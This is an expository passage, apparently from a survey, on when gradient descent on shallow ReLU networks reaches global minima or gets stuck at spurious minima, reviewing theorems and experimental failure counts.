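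The failure persists as the dataset grows. A learning method is consistent if its population loss approaches the lowest possible value as the number of examples increases. Holzmüller and Steinwart proved that gradient descent from this initialization is inconsistent when the width grows more slowly than the number of examples, no inputs lie near zero, and the target is not a straight line on each side. The networks could approximate the target arbitrarily well, but training does not find the weights that do so.

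They tested the prediction with 10,000 runs per width $k$, drawing $k^2$ examples from the six points in each run. The share of runs in which a kink left the interval from −1 to 1 fell roughly like $1/\sqrt k$, even at small widths. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates each gradient from a small batch of examples, behaved similarly with batches of 16 and early stopping. Moving all the labels up by $\Delta$ violates the condition on the intercepts. Kinks still rarely reached the data in small networks with a small $\Delta$, but the share no longer followed the $1/\sqrt k$ rate once the width was much larger than $1/\Delta$.

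A two-dimensional test used 33 examples on 11 rays from the origin, with labels 1, −2 and 1 along each ray. Kinks reached the data more often than in one dimension, though this still happened less often in wider networks. Even when a kink reached the data, the loss often stayed at the level obtained by fitting a separate straight line on each ray.

### Small initial weights

Training can also fail when the kinks start in many different places. In *Early Alignment in Two-Layer Networks Training is a Two-Edged Sword*, Boursier and Flammarion (2024) study networks whose hidden and output weights all start small, at a size of order $\lambda/\sqrt k$. They treat the bias as the weight of an extra input coordinate that always equals 1.

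With $m$ examples and the loss averaged over them, gradient flow changes neuron $j$ according to

$$\frac{dw_j}{dt}=v_jD(w_j),\qquad \frac{dv_j}{dt}=w_j\cdot D(w_j),\qquad D(w)=\frac1m\sum_{i:\,w\cdot x_i>0}\big(y_i-f(x_i)\big)x_i .$$

At first the network outputs almost nothing, so $D(w)$ depends only on the data and on the examples that activate the neuron. The ratio $u=w_j/v_j$, which gives the neuron's direction, follows

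$$\frac{du}{dt}=D-(u\cdot D)\,u .$$

The scale $\lambda$ does not appear in this equation, so it does not affect how fast the neurons turn. But the weights take a time of order $\ln(1/\lambda)$ to grow large enough to affect the output. If $\lambda$ is small, most neurons therefore turn toward a few directions before the network has learned anything. Boursier and Flammarion call this early alignment.

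They proved that it can ruin training on a dataset of three examples. One dataset that meets their conditions has inputs −0.9, 0 and 0.9 with labels 1, 0.1 and 1. Two ReLU neurons can fit it exactly. The least-squares line is the constant 0.7, and half its sum of squared errors is 0.27. Training goes through three phases:

1. Every neuron with a positive output weight that is active on at least one example turns until it is active on all three. Turning toward one example raises its input on the others too, because $1+x_ix_l$ is positive for every pair of inputs.
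2. These neurons grow together and act as a single neuron until the network outputs 0.7 everywhere. Neurons with negative output weights stay small, since all the labels are positive.
3. The errors are now −0.3, 0.6 and −0.3. A neuron with outputs $g_1,g_2,g_3$ and a small output weight $v$ changes the loss by about
$$-0.6\,v\Big(\frac{g_1+g_3}2-g_2\Big).$$
The bracket cannot be negative because the ReLU is convex. A negative $v$ therefore never helps. A positive $v$ helps only if the neuron's kink lies among the examples, but by now every neuron with a positive output weight is either active on all three or dead.

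In *How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent*, a neuron fails because fitting one example pushes it away from the other. Here the examples pull every neuron the same way, leaving too few distinct directions.

The result holds for every width, with the same threshold for $\lambda$. It also holds for an open set of datasets, so small enough changes to the data do not prevent the failure. Boursier and Flammarion ran gradient descent on a dataset slightly outside their conditions and saw the same outcome. After two million steps, each neuron was active on either all of the examples or none of them.

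The proof requires each output weight to start at least as large in magnitude as the length of the neuron's hidden weight vector. Gradient flow keeps $v_j^2-\|w_j\|^2$ constant, so under this condition the output weights never change sign. If every output weight starts strictly larger, training ends at a local minimum. If they start equal, some neurons may shrink to exactly zero, and the endpoint can be a saddle. If the hidden weights start larger instead, some output weights change sign early in training, and training on these three examples reaches a global minimum. On another dataset, however, training from such a start failed to fit the data, ending with a function that five neurons could compute when a fit takes eight.

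### Many examples and a linear target

In a later paper, *Simplicity bias and optimization threshold in two-layer ReLU networks*, Boursier and Flammarion showed that a large dataset can cause the same behavior. The labels are $x\cdot\beta$ plus random noise, and the inputs are as likely to be $-x$ as $x$. With many examples, $D(w)$ at the start is close to its average,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf 1_{w\cdot x>0}\,(x\cdot\beta)\,x\big]=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[xx^\top\big]\beta .$$

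The two sides are equal because replacing $x$ by $-x$ leaves $(x\cdot\beta)x$ unchanged, so any half of the inputs contributes half of the total. The right side does not depend on $w$, so all neurons with positive output weights turn toward one direction, and those with negative output weights turn toward its opposite.

With $d$ input coordinates, the theorem requires at least a constant times $d^3\log d$ examples and a $\lambda$ of at most order $1/d$. With high probability, gradient flow then ends at the difference of two ReLUs. One equals the least-squares fit to the examples with $x\cdot\beta\ge0$, and the other gives the least-squares fit to the rest. The two fits are nearly the same linear function, and the network does not fit the noise, whatever its width. The proof also makes the artificial assumption that no input is nearly perpendicular to $\beta$.

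Experiments without that assumption gave similar results. With $d=5$ and 10,000 neurons, training fitted every label exactly in small datasets. Above about 3,000 examples, it stopped close to the least-squares fit, although the network had 20 times as many parameters as examples. At 5,000 examples, 91% of the neurons pointed almost exactly along the least-squares direction or its opposite.

Stopping at this spurious minimum improved the test loss, bringing it close to the noise level. The test loss was much higher after training on smaller datasets, which the network fitted exactly. The paper also reports this behavior with Adam, with a smooth activation and with a more complex target.

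*When Both Layers Learn* (2026) proves that gradient descent on both layers of a two-neuron ReLU network, starting from small random weights, learns a linear function from finitely many examples. The two neurons quickly line up with the target's direction, which is what a network needs to fit a linear target. With plain Gaussian initial weights, the failure probability does not shrink to zero at this width, so the theorem uses a slightly different initial distribution.

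### Neurons that are dead from the start

Alignment can fail only for particular data, but almost any data can leave a neuron dead from the start. Jentzen and Riekert (2024), in *Non-convergence to global minimizers for Adam and stochastic gradient descent optimization*, proved that this alone makes reaching a global minimum unlikely. Their loss is an average over inputs that fill a box, and their argument has three parts:

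1. A neuron that starts dead on the whole box stays dead under SGD, momentum, Adam and several related methods.
2. A network with $k$ neurons, one of them dead, computes the same function as a network with $k-1$ neurons.
3. If no network fits the target exactly, the best network with $k$ neurons is strictly better than the best one with $k-1$. Some additional neuron always correlates with the remaining errors.

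A run can therefore reach the lowest loss only if no neuron starts dead. If each of the $k$ neurons starts dead independently with probability $p$, the probability that none does is $(1-p)^k$, which is at most $e^{-pk}$. With one input between −1 and 1 and independent standard normal weight $w$ and bias $b$, a neuron is dead when $b<-|w|$, so $p=\tfrac14$. A network with 20 neurons then reaches a global minimum with probability at most about 0.3%.

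The bound weakens quickly as the number of inputs grows. If ten inputs each range from −1 to 1, a neuron is dead only when $b$ is below minus the sum of the absolute values of its ten weights, which happens less than once in 70,000 draws. The bound is therefore uninformative for networks with fewer than tens of thousands of neurons. With zero initial biases and inputs on both sides of zero, no neuron starts dead, so the theorem does not apply. It also does not apply when the network can fit the target exactly.

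Adding $k-l$ dead neurons to the best network with $l$ neurons also produces a local minimum of the larger network, because small changes leave the extra neurons dead. If no network fits the target exactly and a best network of each size exists, a network with $k$ neurons therefore has local minima at $k+1$ or more different loss levels.

*Non-convergence to global minimizers in data driven supervised deep learning* extends the non-convergence result to deep ReLU networks. *Non-convergence to the optimal risk for Adam and stochastic gradient descent optimization* (Do, Jentzen and Riekert, 2025) covers fully connected networks of any size whose activation is constant on some interval. Do and colleagues proved that training has a positive probability of staying above the lowest loss. This is stronger than proving that training can miss a minimum point, because it also rules out approaching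 the lowest loss without reaching it. They note that the theorem does not show how large the probability is, but they proved that it approaches one for very deep networks.

### How good the reached points are

A network that misses the global minimum can still have a low loss. Suppose the target is $x^2$ on an interval and a quarter of the neurons are dead. The lowest loss of a ReLU network with $k$ neurons falls like $1/k^4$ for this target, so the remaining neurons can still reach a loss within a factor of about $(4/3)^4\approx3.2$ of the best loss, and both losses go to zero as the network grows. Jentzen and Riekert state that their theorem does not rule out such good local minima.

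In *Convergence to good non-optimal critical points in the training of neural networks*, Ibragimov, Jentzen and Riekert (2022) proved that training converges to non-optimal critical points with low loss in a very simplified setting. The network has one input, the target is increasing, and gradient flow trains only the biases. The activation clips its input to the range from 0 to 1. The hidden weights start extremely large, so each neuron is almost a step, and the output weights are small and positive. Training can only slide the steps sideways and shift the whole function up or down. With $k$ neurons, the loss ends below $Ck^{-\kappa}$ with probability at least $1-Ck^{-\kappa}$, for some positive constants $C$ and $\kappa$. The loss still has many spurious minima, but training very probably avoids all the bad ones. Ibragimov and colleagues also proved a similar, more restrictive result for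 the ReLU.

They also ran simulations that trained all the parameters of shallow and deeper networks, using SGD and Adam with standard initializations. The runs did not reach the global minimum, but their final loss was very close to it. The evidence that training reaches good points in these realistic settings is therefore experimental.

### A convolutional network with two outcomes

If the labels come from a teacher that the student can copy, the same training procedure can succeed in some runs and fail in others. Du, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Gradient Descent Learns One-hidden-layer CNN*, studied a small convolutional network, which applies one weight vector $w$ to several separate patches $Z_j$ of the input:

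$$f(Z)=\sum_j a_j\max(0,w\cdot Z_j).$$

The teacher has the same form as the student, with weights $w^*$ and $a^*$, and the inputs are Gaussian. Du and colleagues proved that the population loss has a spurious minimum. They also proved that gradient descent from random weights has a constant probability of recovering the teacher and a constant probability of ending at the spurious minimum. Their gradient descent uses weight normalization, which separates the direction of $w$ from its length.

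Both outcomes are easy to derive when the teacher's output weights $a^*_j$ add up to zero. Let $w$ and $w^*$ have length 1, let $\varphi$ be the angle between them, and let $g(\varphi)$ be the average product of $\max(0,w\cdot x)$ and $\max(0,w^*\cdot x)$ over Gaussian inputs, as in Safran and Shamir's closed-form loss. It decreases as the angle grows and equals $\tfrac1{2\pi}$ at 90°. Half the mean squared error depends on the angle only through the term $-g(\varphi)\,a\cdot a^*$. The vector $w$ therefore turns toward $w^*$ if $a\cdot a^*$ is positive and away from it if $a\cdot a^*$ is negative. The output weights follow

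$$\frac{d(a\cdot a^*)}{dt}=-\frac{\pi-1}{2\pi}\,(a\cdot a^*)+\Big(g(\varphi)-\frac1{2\pi}\Big)\|a^*\|^2 ,$$

where the last bracket is positive exactly when $\varphi$ is below 90°.

If training starts with an angle below 90° between $w$ and $w^*$ and a positive $a\cdot a^*$, each keeps improving the other, and the student recovers the teacher. If it starts with an angle above 90° and a negative $a\cdot a^*$, both get worse until $w$ points directly away from $w^*$ and $a$ approaches $-a^*/(\pi-1)$. This is the spurious minimum, which leaves about 78% of the variance of the teacher's output unexplained. A symmetric random start falls into each of these two cases with probability $\tfrac14$, so success and failure each have probability at least $\tfrac14$. Restarting makes failure unlikely, since the probability that 16 independent runs all fail is at most about 1%.

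*Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) studies how a new ReLU neuron learns a new feature during fine-tuning. The loss has spurious minima, so the proof requires the neuron to start outside their basins of attraction. For this, the input dimension must be at least on the order of the square of the network's width. The neuron then moves very slowly for a time proportional to the width before it converges quickly to the optimal weights.

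### Very wide networks

*Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks* (Du, Zhai and colleagues, 2018) proves that gradient descent from a random start converges to a global minimum when a shallow ReLU network is wide enough, the loss is squared error, and no two inputs are parallel. The loss falls to zero exponentially fast. The required width depends on the data.

The proof follows the errors on the training examples instead of the weights. Under gradient flow, the list of errors $r$ obeys

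$$\frac{dr}{dt}=-\frac1m\,K\,r,$$

where entry $(i,l)$ of the matrix $K$ is the inner product of the gradients of the network's outputs on examples $i$ and $l$. If all the eigenvalues of $K$ stay above some positive number, every error shrinks exponentially. In a very wide network, no single neuron has to move far to change the output, so $K$ stays close to its initial value. When no two inputs are parallel and the initial weights are random, that initial matrix has only positive eigenvalues.

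The weights also barely move in Holzmüller and Steinwart's setting, yet training fails there. On their data, the network has only a slope and an intercept on each side, so $K$ has rank four at any width. The combination

$$r(1)-2r(2)+r(3)$$

of the errors on the right-hand side never changes, because a straight line contributes nothing to it. The six labels consist entirely of this pattern and its mirror image on the left.

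Random initial biases would remove the obstacle. Without biases, one-dimensional inputs are all parallel, and so are pairs such as $x$ and $2x$ in any dimension. Adding a coordinate equal to 1 to every input makes distinct inputs non-parallel, and the random weights on this coordinate are the biases. For one-dimensional inputs, the kinks are then spread over the line at the start, and a wide enough network has some between every pair of neighboring examples, so it can fit the data without moving the kinks. Holzmüller and Steinwart leave open whether the kinks of a moderately wide network move to suitable places when they start at random.

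The size of the initial weights determines how training behaves in a wide network. In Du and colleagues' setting, the features hardly change during training, which Boursier and Flammarion associate with poor results on new data. With small initial weights, the neurons can learn features, but training may end at a spurious minimum. Boursier and Flammarion suggest an intermediate scale as a practical compromise, but theory does not cover it yet.

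### Infinitely wide networks

Chizat and Bach (2018), in *On the Global Convergence of Gradient Descent for Over-parameterized Models*, studied the limit of infinite width with initial weights small enough for the neurons to move substantially. They proved that if the activation is smooth, the neurons initially point in every direction, and training converges, then it converges to a global minimum. At any other point, growing a neuron in some direction would lower the loss, and some neuron already points that way.

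Boursier and Flammarion's three-example failure holds in the same limit. The difference is that a ReLU and a finite dataset make $D(w)$ jump. A neuron that is barely inactive on every example never moves, while a neighbor that is barely active on one example turns away at full speed. This opens a gap between them, and no neuron points in the directions inside it. With a smooth activation, nearby neurons move at nearly the same speed, so no gap can open in finite time. Infinitely many inputs also remove the jump, and Boursier and Flammarion cite a 2020 theorem by Wojtowytsch that covers ReLU networks in this case.

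*Gradient Descent on Two ReLU Neurons* shows that when a student network with two neurons starts from small weights and trains on infinitely many Gaussian inputs, its neurons first align with each other and later split apart.

The theorems therefore require different starts, widths and data:

| Result | Initial weights | Width | Data | Where training ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holzmüller and Steinwart | Hidden weights of order 1, output weights of order $1/\sqrt k$, zero biases | Any, with failure more likely in wider networks | One dimension, none at zero, least-squares line on each side through the origin | A separate least-squares line on each side |
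| Boursier and Flammarion | Both layers of order $\lambda/\sqrt k$ with small $\lambda$ | Any, including infinite | An open set of three-example datasets | The least-squares fit |
| *Simplicity bias and optimization threshold in two-layer ReLU networks* | The same, with $\lambda$ at most of order $1/d$ | Any | Noisy linear labels, at least order $d^3\log d$ examples | Close to the least-squares fit |
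| Jentzen and Riekert | Random, including the biases | Failure probability approaches one as the width grows | A target that no network fits exactly | Above the lowest loss, possibly only slightly |
| Ibragimov and colleagues | Very large hidden weights, small positive output weights, only biases trained | Large | One dimension, increasing target | Close to the lowest loss |
| Du and colleagues, convolutional network | Random, with weight normalization | Fixed by the teacher | Gaussian inputs | Global or spurious minimum, each with constant probability |
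| Du and colleagues, wide network | Random, large enough that weights barely move | Very large, depending on the data | No two inputs parallel | Global minimum |
| Chizat and Bach | Both layers of order $1/\sqrt k$, covering all directions | Infinite | Any, with a smooth activation | Global minimum, if training converges |

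## Experiments that count how often training gets stuck

Most theorems about training cover special starting weights and do not give a failure rate for an ordinary network. Researchers measure that rate by training the same network many times from random weights and counting the runs that end above the lowest loss. Such a run may have reached a local minimum, stalled on a plateau or near a saddle, or been stopped too early, and the experiments differ in how well they tell these cases apart.

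### Four points that two neurons can separate

The flattened XOR dataset of Świrszcz and colleagues has the points $(1,0)$ and $(0.2,0.6)$ in one class and $(0,1)$ and $(0.6,0.2)$ in the other. The four points form a trapezoid ten times as long as it is high. Each diagonal joins two points of the same class, so no straight line separates the classes. They trained networks with two to seven hidden neurons and counted the runs that ended with no training error:

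| Hidden neurons | ReLU, gradient descent | ReLU, Adam | Sigmoid, gradient descent | Sigmoid, Adam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16% | 7% | 62% | 0% |
| 3 | 33% | 34% | 100% | 0% |
| 4 | 66% | 50% | 100% | 2% |
| 5 | 68% | 51% | 100% | 27% |
| 6 | 69% | 61% | 100% | 17% |
| 7 | 86% | 69% | 100% | 58% |

A third of the gradient descent runs with four ReLU neurons failed, although two neurons are enough for this task. On the ordinary XOR square, four ReLU neurons succeeded slightly more often, in 70% of runs with gradient descent and 68% with Adam. In the failed runs, the network was almost linear near the four points. Świrszcz and colleagues suspect that most of the points ended up in one linear region of the network. If so, these failures resemble the minima at the least-squares fit.

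The sigmoid columns are harder to interpret. With three neurons, gradient descent always succeeded and Adam never did, although both methods minimize the same loss. Spurious minima alone therefore cannot explain Adam's failures. Adam may move the weights to a worse region, or it may only be slower. Świrszcz and colleagues do not report step sizes or training times that would show which. They also had no proof that any failed run had reached a local minimum.

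### Certified failures with a teacher network

Safran and Shamir removed this ambiguity by applying their computer-assisted proof to the points where training ended. They used teachers with up to 20 neurons and students with at least as many neurons as the teacher, but no more than 20. For each pair of sizes, they ran gradient descent 1,000 times on the population loss, with the input dimension equal to the number of teacher neurons. The student's weight vectors started with random directions and lengths of about 1, and the step size was 0.1.

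Safran and Shamir counted a run as reaching a global minimum if its final loss was below 0.001. No run ended between 0.001 and 0.01, so any threshold in that range would give the same count. They then checked that the end points of the remaining runs were close to exact spurious minima. The check failed for only three pairs of sizes, and for at most 2.4% of the runs at any of them.

When the student and teacher had equal widths, the share of runs that got stuck rose from 0.3% at six neurons to 34.6% at ten and 94% at twenty. Adding one neuron to the student lowered this share, for example from 89.7% to 20.9% for a teacher with 17 neurons. But the share with one extra neuron also grew with the teacher's width, from 0.1% at eight neurons to 49.1% at nineteen. With two or more extra neurons, none of the 1,000 runs for each pair of sizes got stuck, which is still compatible with a true rate of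 up to about 0.3% for any one pair.

The stuck runs still fit the teacher well. With 20 neurons, their average loss was 0.033, which leaves about 1% of the variance of the teacher's output unexplained, compared with about 27% for the best linear function. The number of stuck runs is therefore a poor measure of how bad the results are.

### Families of minima with different numbers of reversed neurons

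Huang and colleagues repeated these counts with 10,000 starts per size and sorted the outcomes. They tracked the inner products between neurons instead of the weights. These inner products determine the gradient when the inputs are Gaussian, and 17 student and 17 teacher neurons have 442 of them, however many inputs there are. Differential equations for these numbers closely match simulated training of actual networks. The results also hold for stochastic gradient descent on fresh examples if the learning rate is small enough.

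To find the minima, they assumed that all student neurons pointing against a teacher neuron behave alike, and that all the others do too. For equal widths, this leaves 11 equations, which they solved for each number of reversed neurons. The simulated runs ended at losses close to the predicted ones. The table gives the share of runs that reached each family for a teacher with 17 neurons:

| Reversed neurons | 17 student neurons | 18 student neurons | 19 student neurons |
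|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (global minimum) | 13.09% | 59.29% | 99.63% |
| 1 | 27.52% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| 2 | 29.05% | 2.10% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 18.94% | 10.83% | 0.31% |
| 4 | 7.55% | 8.99% | 0.00% |

The columns for 17 and 18 neurons do not add up to 100%, partly because some runs ended with more than four reversed neurons.

The first extra neuron mainly removes the minima with the fewest reversed neurons, which also have the lowest loss. To test why, Huang and colleagues added an inactive neuron to a student at a spurious minimum and moved all the weights slightly at random. Training then left the point even after tiny changes, whereas a student with the teacher's width returned to it. Minima with two or more reversed neurons can still exist in the wider network, but not as simple copies of the narrower network's minima.

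Their finding that no minimum with one reversed neuron survives seems to conflict with Arjevani and Field's calculation, in which that family survives one extra neuron. It also seems to conflict with a minimum that Safran and Shamir certified for eight teacher and nine student neurons, where two student neurons point against the same teacher neuron. The conflict may only come from how reversed neurons are counted, since such a point has one unmatched teacher neuron but two reversed student neurons.

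Constraining the weights did not help. Huang and colleagues fixed the length of every student neuron, and when the student and teacher had equal width, 14% of runs reached the global minimum, about the same share as without the constraint. They also forced the neurons to stay perpendicular to one another. This rules out the known spurious minima, because the aligned neurons can no longer adjust to compensate for the reversed ones. The teacher satisfies the constraint, so a perfect fit is still possible. Yet no run with 17 neurons came close, and the final losses were between 0.18 and 0.30.

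Reversed neurons also appeared with leaky ReLUs, but not with a sigmoid-shaped activation, for which Huang and colleagues tried only a few starts.

### Conflicting counts

Huang and colleagues give two very different success rates for 19 student neurons and 17 teacher neurons. The table above gives 99.63%. A second table, comparing training methods, gives 77.50% for plain gradient descent and 99.48% when training also adjusts the output weights. Both tables use 10,000 starts, so chance can change each figure by at most about a percentage point. Huang and colleagues do not explain the difference.

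Safran and Shamir's results support the higher figure. They saw no stuck runs in 1,000, which would be practically impossible if 22.5% of runs got stuck. The lower figure may come from counting unfinished runs as failures. The loss of a student with extra neurons is not strongly convex near a global minimum, so training can converge slowly there.

With 18 student neurons, the same paper reports success rates of 59.29%, 64.18% and 57.50%. The last comes from a repeat of Safran and Shamir's experiment for many sizes, in an appendix. The next table compares the shares of runs that ended at a spurious minimum.

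| Teacher neurons | Equal width, Safran and Shamir | Equal width, Huang and colleagues | One extra neuron, Safran and Shamir | One extra neuron, Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 12.6% | 13.2% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 34.6% | 33.3% | 0.1% | 1.9% |
| 12 | 58.5% | 54.6% | 0.3% | 5.7% |
| 14 | 73.6% | 71.7% | 5.5% | 13.5% |
| 17 | 89.7% | 86.8% | 20.9% | 36.9% |
| 19 | 93.4% | 92.5% | 49.1% | 51.5% |

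Huang and colleagues say their counts closely agree with Safran and Shamir's earlier ones. This is true when the student and teacher have equal widths, but with one extra student neuron the gap reaches 16 points, far more than chance allows. Safran and Shamir used as many inputs as teacher neurons, so a random student neuron already overlaps noticeably with the teacher's neurons. Huang and colleagues study high-dimensional inputs, where random vectors start out nearly perpendicular. This difference might explain part of the gap, though it would have to matter much less at equal widths. In both experiments, one extra neuron helps a great deal, and the benefit shrinks as the teacher grows.

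### Image classifiers and other real data

Nobody knows the lowest possible loss for most real datasets, but a training loss near zero shows that a run did not get stuck. Goldblum and colleagues used this to test networks on photographs. Besides the fully connected network that got stuck at a linear classifier, they trained ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer convolutional network, and repeated the tests on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes:

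| Network and data | Start | Final loss |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | Default | 0.00014 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | Biases raised by 20 | 2.307 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | Biases between −10 and 10 | 2.303 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | Default | 0.0003 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | Biases raised by 20 | 4.605 |
| Fully connected, CIFAR-100 | Default | 0.026 |
| Fully connected, CIFAR-100 | Biases between −5 and 5 | 2.16 |
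| Fully connected, CIFAR-100 | Biases raised by 10 | 4.605 |

Assigning equal probability to every class gives a loss of about 2.303 on CIFAR-10 and $\ln100\approx4.605$ on CIFAR-100, so the ResNets with unusual biases learned almost nothing. Goldblum and colleagues report only one final loss for each start, so the table does not show how often a default start fails.

Small networks sometimes fail to train on real data from ordinary random initializations. *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026) trained six small architectures on the Wisconsin breast cancer data, a standard two-class medical dataset, using five random seeds for each. One of the 30 networks, with five hidden layers of five neurons each, ended at 63% test accuracy, about the same as always predicting the more common class (62.7%). A dead layer would produce this result. One failure in 30 runs is too few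 to estimate the failure rate precisely, and a network five neurons wide is unusually narrow.

### When a stalled run is not at a minimum

A high final loss and a small gradient do not prove that training has reached a local minimum. Frye, Simon and colleagues (2020), in *Critical Point-Finding Methods Reveal Gradient-Flat Regions of Deep Network Losses*, showed that even methods designed to find critical points often stop elsewhere. Such methods look for a step $p$ that makes the gradient $g$ vanish, using the Hessian $H$ to predict how the gradient changes:

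$$g+Hp=0 .$$

If $Hg=0$, the loss is linear along the gradient to second order. According to the Hessian, no step will then reduce the gradient, so the method stops, although the gradient need not be small. Frye and colleagues call such a point gradient-flat.

Their example, reduced to one variable, is $f(x)=\tfrac14x^4-3x^2+9x$. Its slope is $x^3-6x+9$ and its curvature is $3x^2-6$. At $x=\sqrt2$ the curvature is zero and the slope is about 3.34, which is lower than at any nearby point. A method that minimizes the size of the slope gets stuck there, but gradient descent would continue downhill to $x=-3$, the only critical point.

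To see how common this is in practice, they ran one such method, Newton-MR, 100 times on a small autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its input. It had two hidden layers and learned from 10,000 images of handwritten digits, shrunk to 4 by 4 pixels. After 500 iterations, the outcomes were:

- In 14% of the runs, the squared gradient was below $10^{-10}$, so they had probably found critical points.
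- In 28%, the method had stopped in a gradient-flat region.
- The remaining 58% were at neither kind of point.

The likely critical points all had some directions of negative curvature, so they were not minima either. Their loss equaled that of a network with all weights at zero. In a separate test on 50 images of digits with random labels, Frye and colleagues did find a bad local minimum, although the network had more parameters than it needed to fit the labels.

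These results weaken an influential argument that large networks have no bad local minima. Numerical support for the argument came from a 2014 study by Yann Dauphin and colleagues and from later work, which found that high-loss critical points have many directions of negative curvature. Frye and colleagues saw the same pattern among points that were mostly not critical. They suspect that the earlier studies also collected gradient-flat points, but could not confirm this because the 2014 study reports no gradient cutoff.

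The same caution applies to the experiments by Goldblum and colleagues. None of their networks reached a squared gradient as low as $10^{-10}$, though a suitable cutoff depends on the network. They estimated a smallest Hessian eigenvalue of about 0.016 for the run that started at the linear classifier, which would indicate a strict minimum. But the largest eigenvalue was about 114,000, so the estimate would need to be accurate to about one part in ten million relative to that eigenvalue. Their proof that a local minimum exists at the linear classifier is stronger evidence.

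Channels to infinity cause the same problem. Martinelli and colleagues had to inspect the weights and how they were still moving to recognize these channels, so an experiment that records only the final loss would count runs in these channels as stuck at ordinary minima.

### From small synthetic networks to large ones

With synthetic data, researchers can calculate the lowest possible loss and check whether training reaches it. *Minimal-Norm Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Classification* (2026) does this for networks with one input and two classes that alternate along the line. Each dataset has $r_0$ class changes and $(r_0/2)^2$ examples, so 20 changes give 100 examples. The study finds the global minimum by solving a convex problem, then compares it with the result of training with Adam and a small penalty on the weights. Without a linear skip connection, the best runs reached the global minimum,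 but the average and worst runs typically ended well above it. With a skip connection, training consistently reached the minimum or came close.

Small experiments are a less reliable guide to how the failure rate changes with size. In Safran and Shamir's data, 5.5% of runs got stuck when the teacher and student both had seven neurons, and 5.5% also got stuck when the teacher had 14 and the student had 15. The extra neuron thus seems to postpone the problem to larger teachers. Two extra neurons may do the same, but the experiments stop at 20 neurons, which is too few to tell. Proofs that spurious minima exist, such as Zimmermann and colleagues' proof for every student width, don't show how often training gets stuck. Real data have no teacher width to compare with, so it is unclear what "one extra neuron" would mean for an image classifier.

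Experiments on the population loss also leave out the randomness of a finite sample. *Benign population landscapes do not transfer to empirical risk minimization* (2026) proves that this randomness can matter for losses with kinks, even in very large samples. In the problem it studies, with any fixed dimension of at least four, the probability that the training loss has a spurious minimum stays above 13.6% as the number of examples $n$ grows without limit. The minima form near saddles of the population loss. A simplified one-dimensional version is

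$$\frac{|x|}{\sqrt n}-x^2 .$$

The first term comes from sampling and the second is the downward curvature of the saddle. For every $n$, the kink outweighs the curvature close enough to zero and creates a local minimum there. But the loss rises by only $1/(4n)$ before it falls again, so in this version the minimum becomes very shallow as $n$ grows.

The number of examples can change the picture in the other direction. *Favorability of Loss Landscape with Weight Decay* (2025) counts activation patterns that contain spurious minima, instead of training runs. For $n$ examples with $d$ input coordinates, the share is close to zero above a width of about

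$$4\sum_{i=0}^{d-1}\binom{n-1}{i}.$$

This is twice the number of activation patterns that a single neuron without a bias can have, so each pattern can have one neuron with a positive output weight and one with a negative. With ten examples, the threshold is 40 neurons for two input coordinates and 1,024 for five. In one set of experiments with many more examples, however, the share of patterns with spurious minima seemed to vanish even in networks with far fewer neurons than the threshold. Results from a handful of examples can therefore make spurious minima look more common than they are in larger datasets.

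Input dimension also affects how often training gets stuck. The flattened XOR dataset has four points with only two coordinates each, so a change that helps one point easily hurts another. Random inputs with many coordinates are almost perpendicular and interfere much less. For such inputs, Dana, Pillaud-Vivien and Bach (2025) proved in *Convergence of Shallow ReLU Networks on Weakly Interacting Data* that gradient flow reaches zero loss with high probability, even if the network has few neurons. The main conditions are that the output weights start at least as large as the hidden weight vectors, that no label is zero, and that the number of coordinates is at least a constant times $n^2$ for $n$ examples.

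The required width follows from a short count. Each example needs at least one neuron that is active on it and whose output weight has the same sign as its label. A random neuron meets both conditions with probability $\tfrac14$, so with $p$ neurons the probability that some example has no suitable neuron is at most

$$n\left(\tfrac34\right)^p .$$

If every example has a suitable neuron at the start, each example keeps at least one active neuron throughout training, and the loss falls to zero. With 100 examples and 37 neurons, the probability of failure is less than 1%.

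Typical datasets are far from meeting the condition on the number of coordinates. If the unknown constant were 1, the theorem would cover only about 55 of the 50,000 training photographs in CIFAR-10. Real photographs also resemble one another much more than random vectors do.
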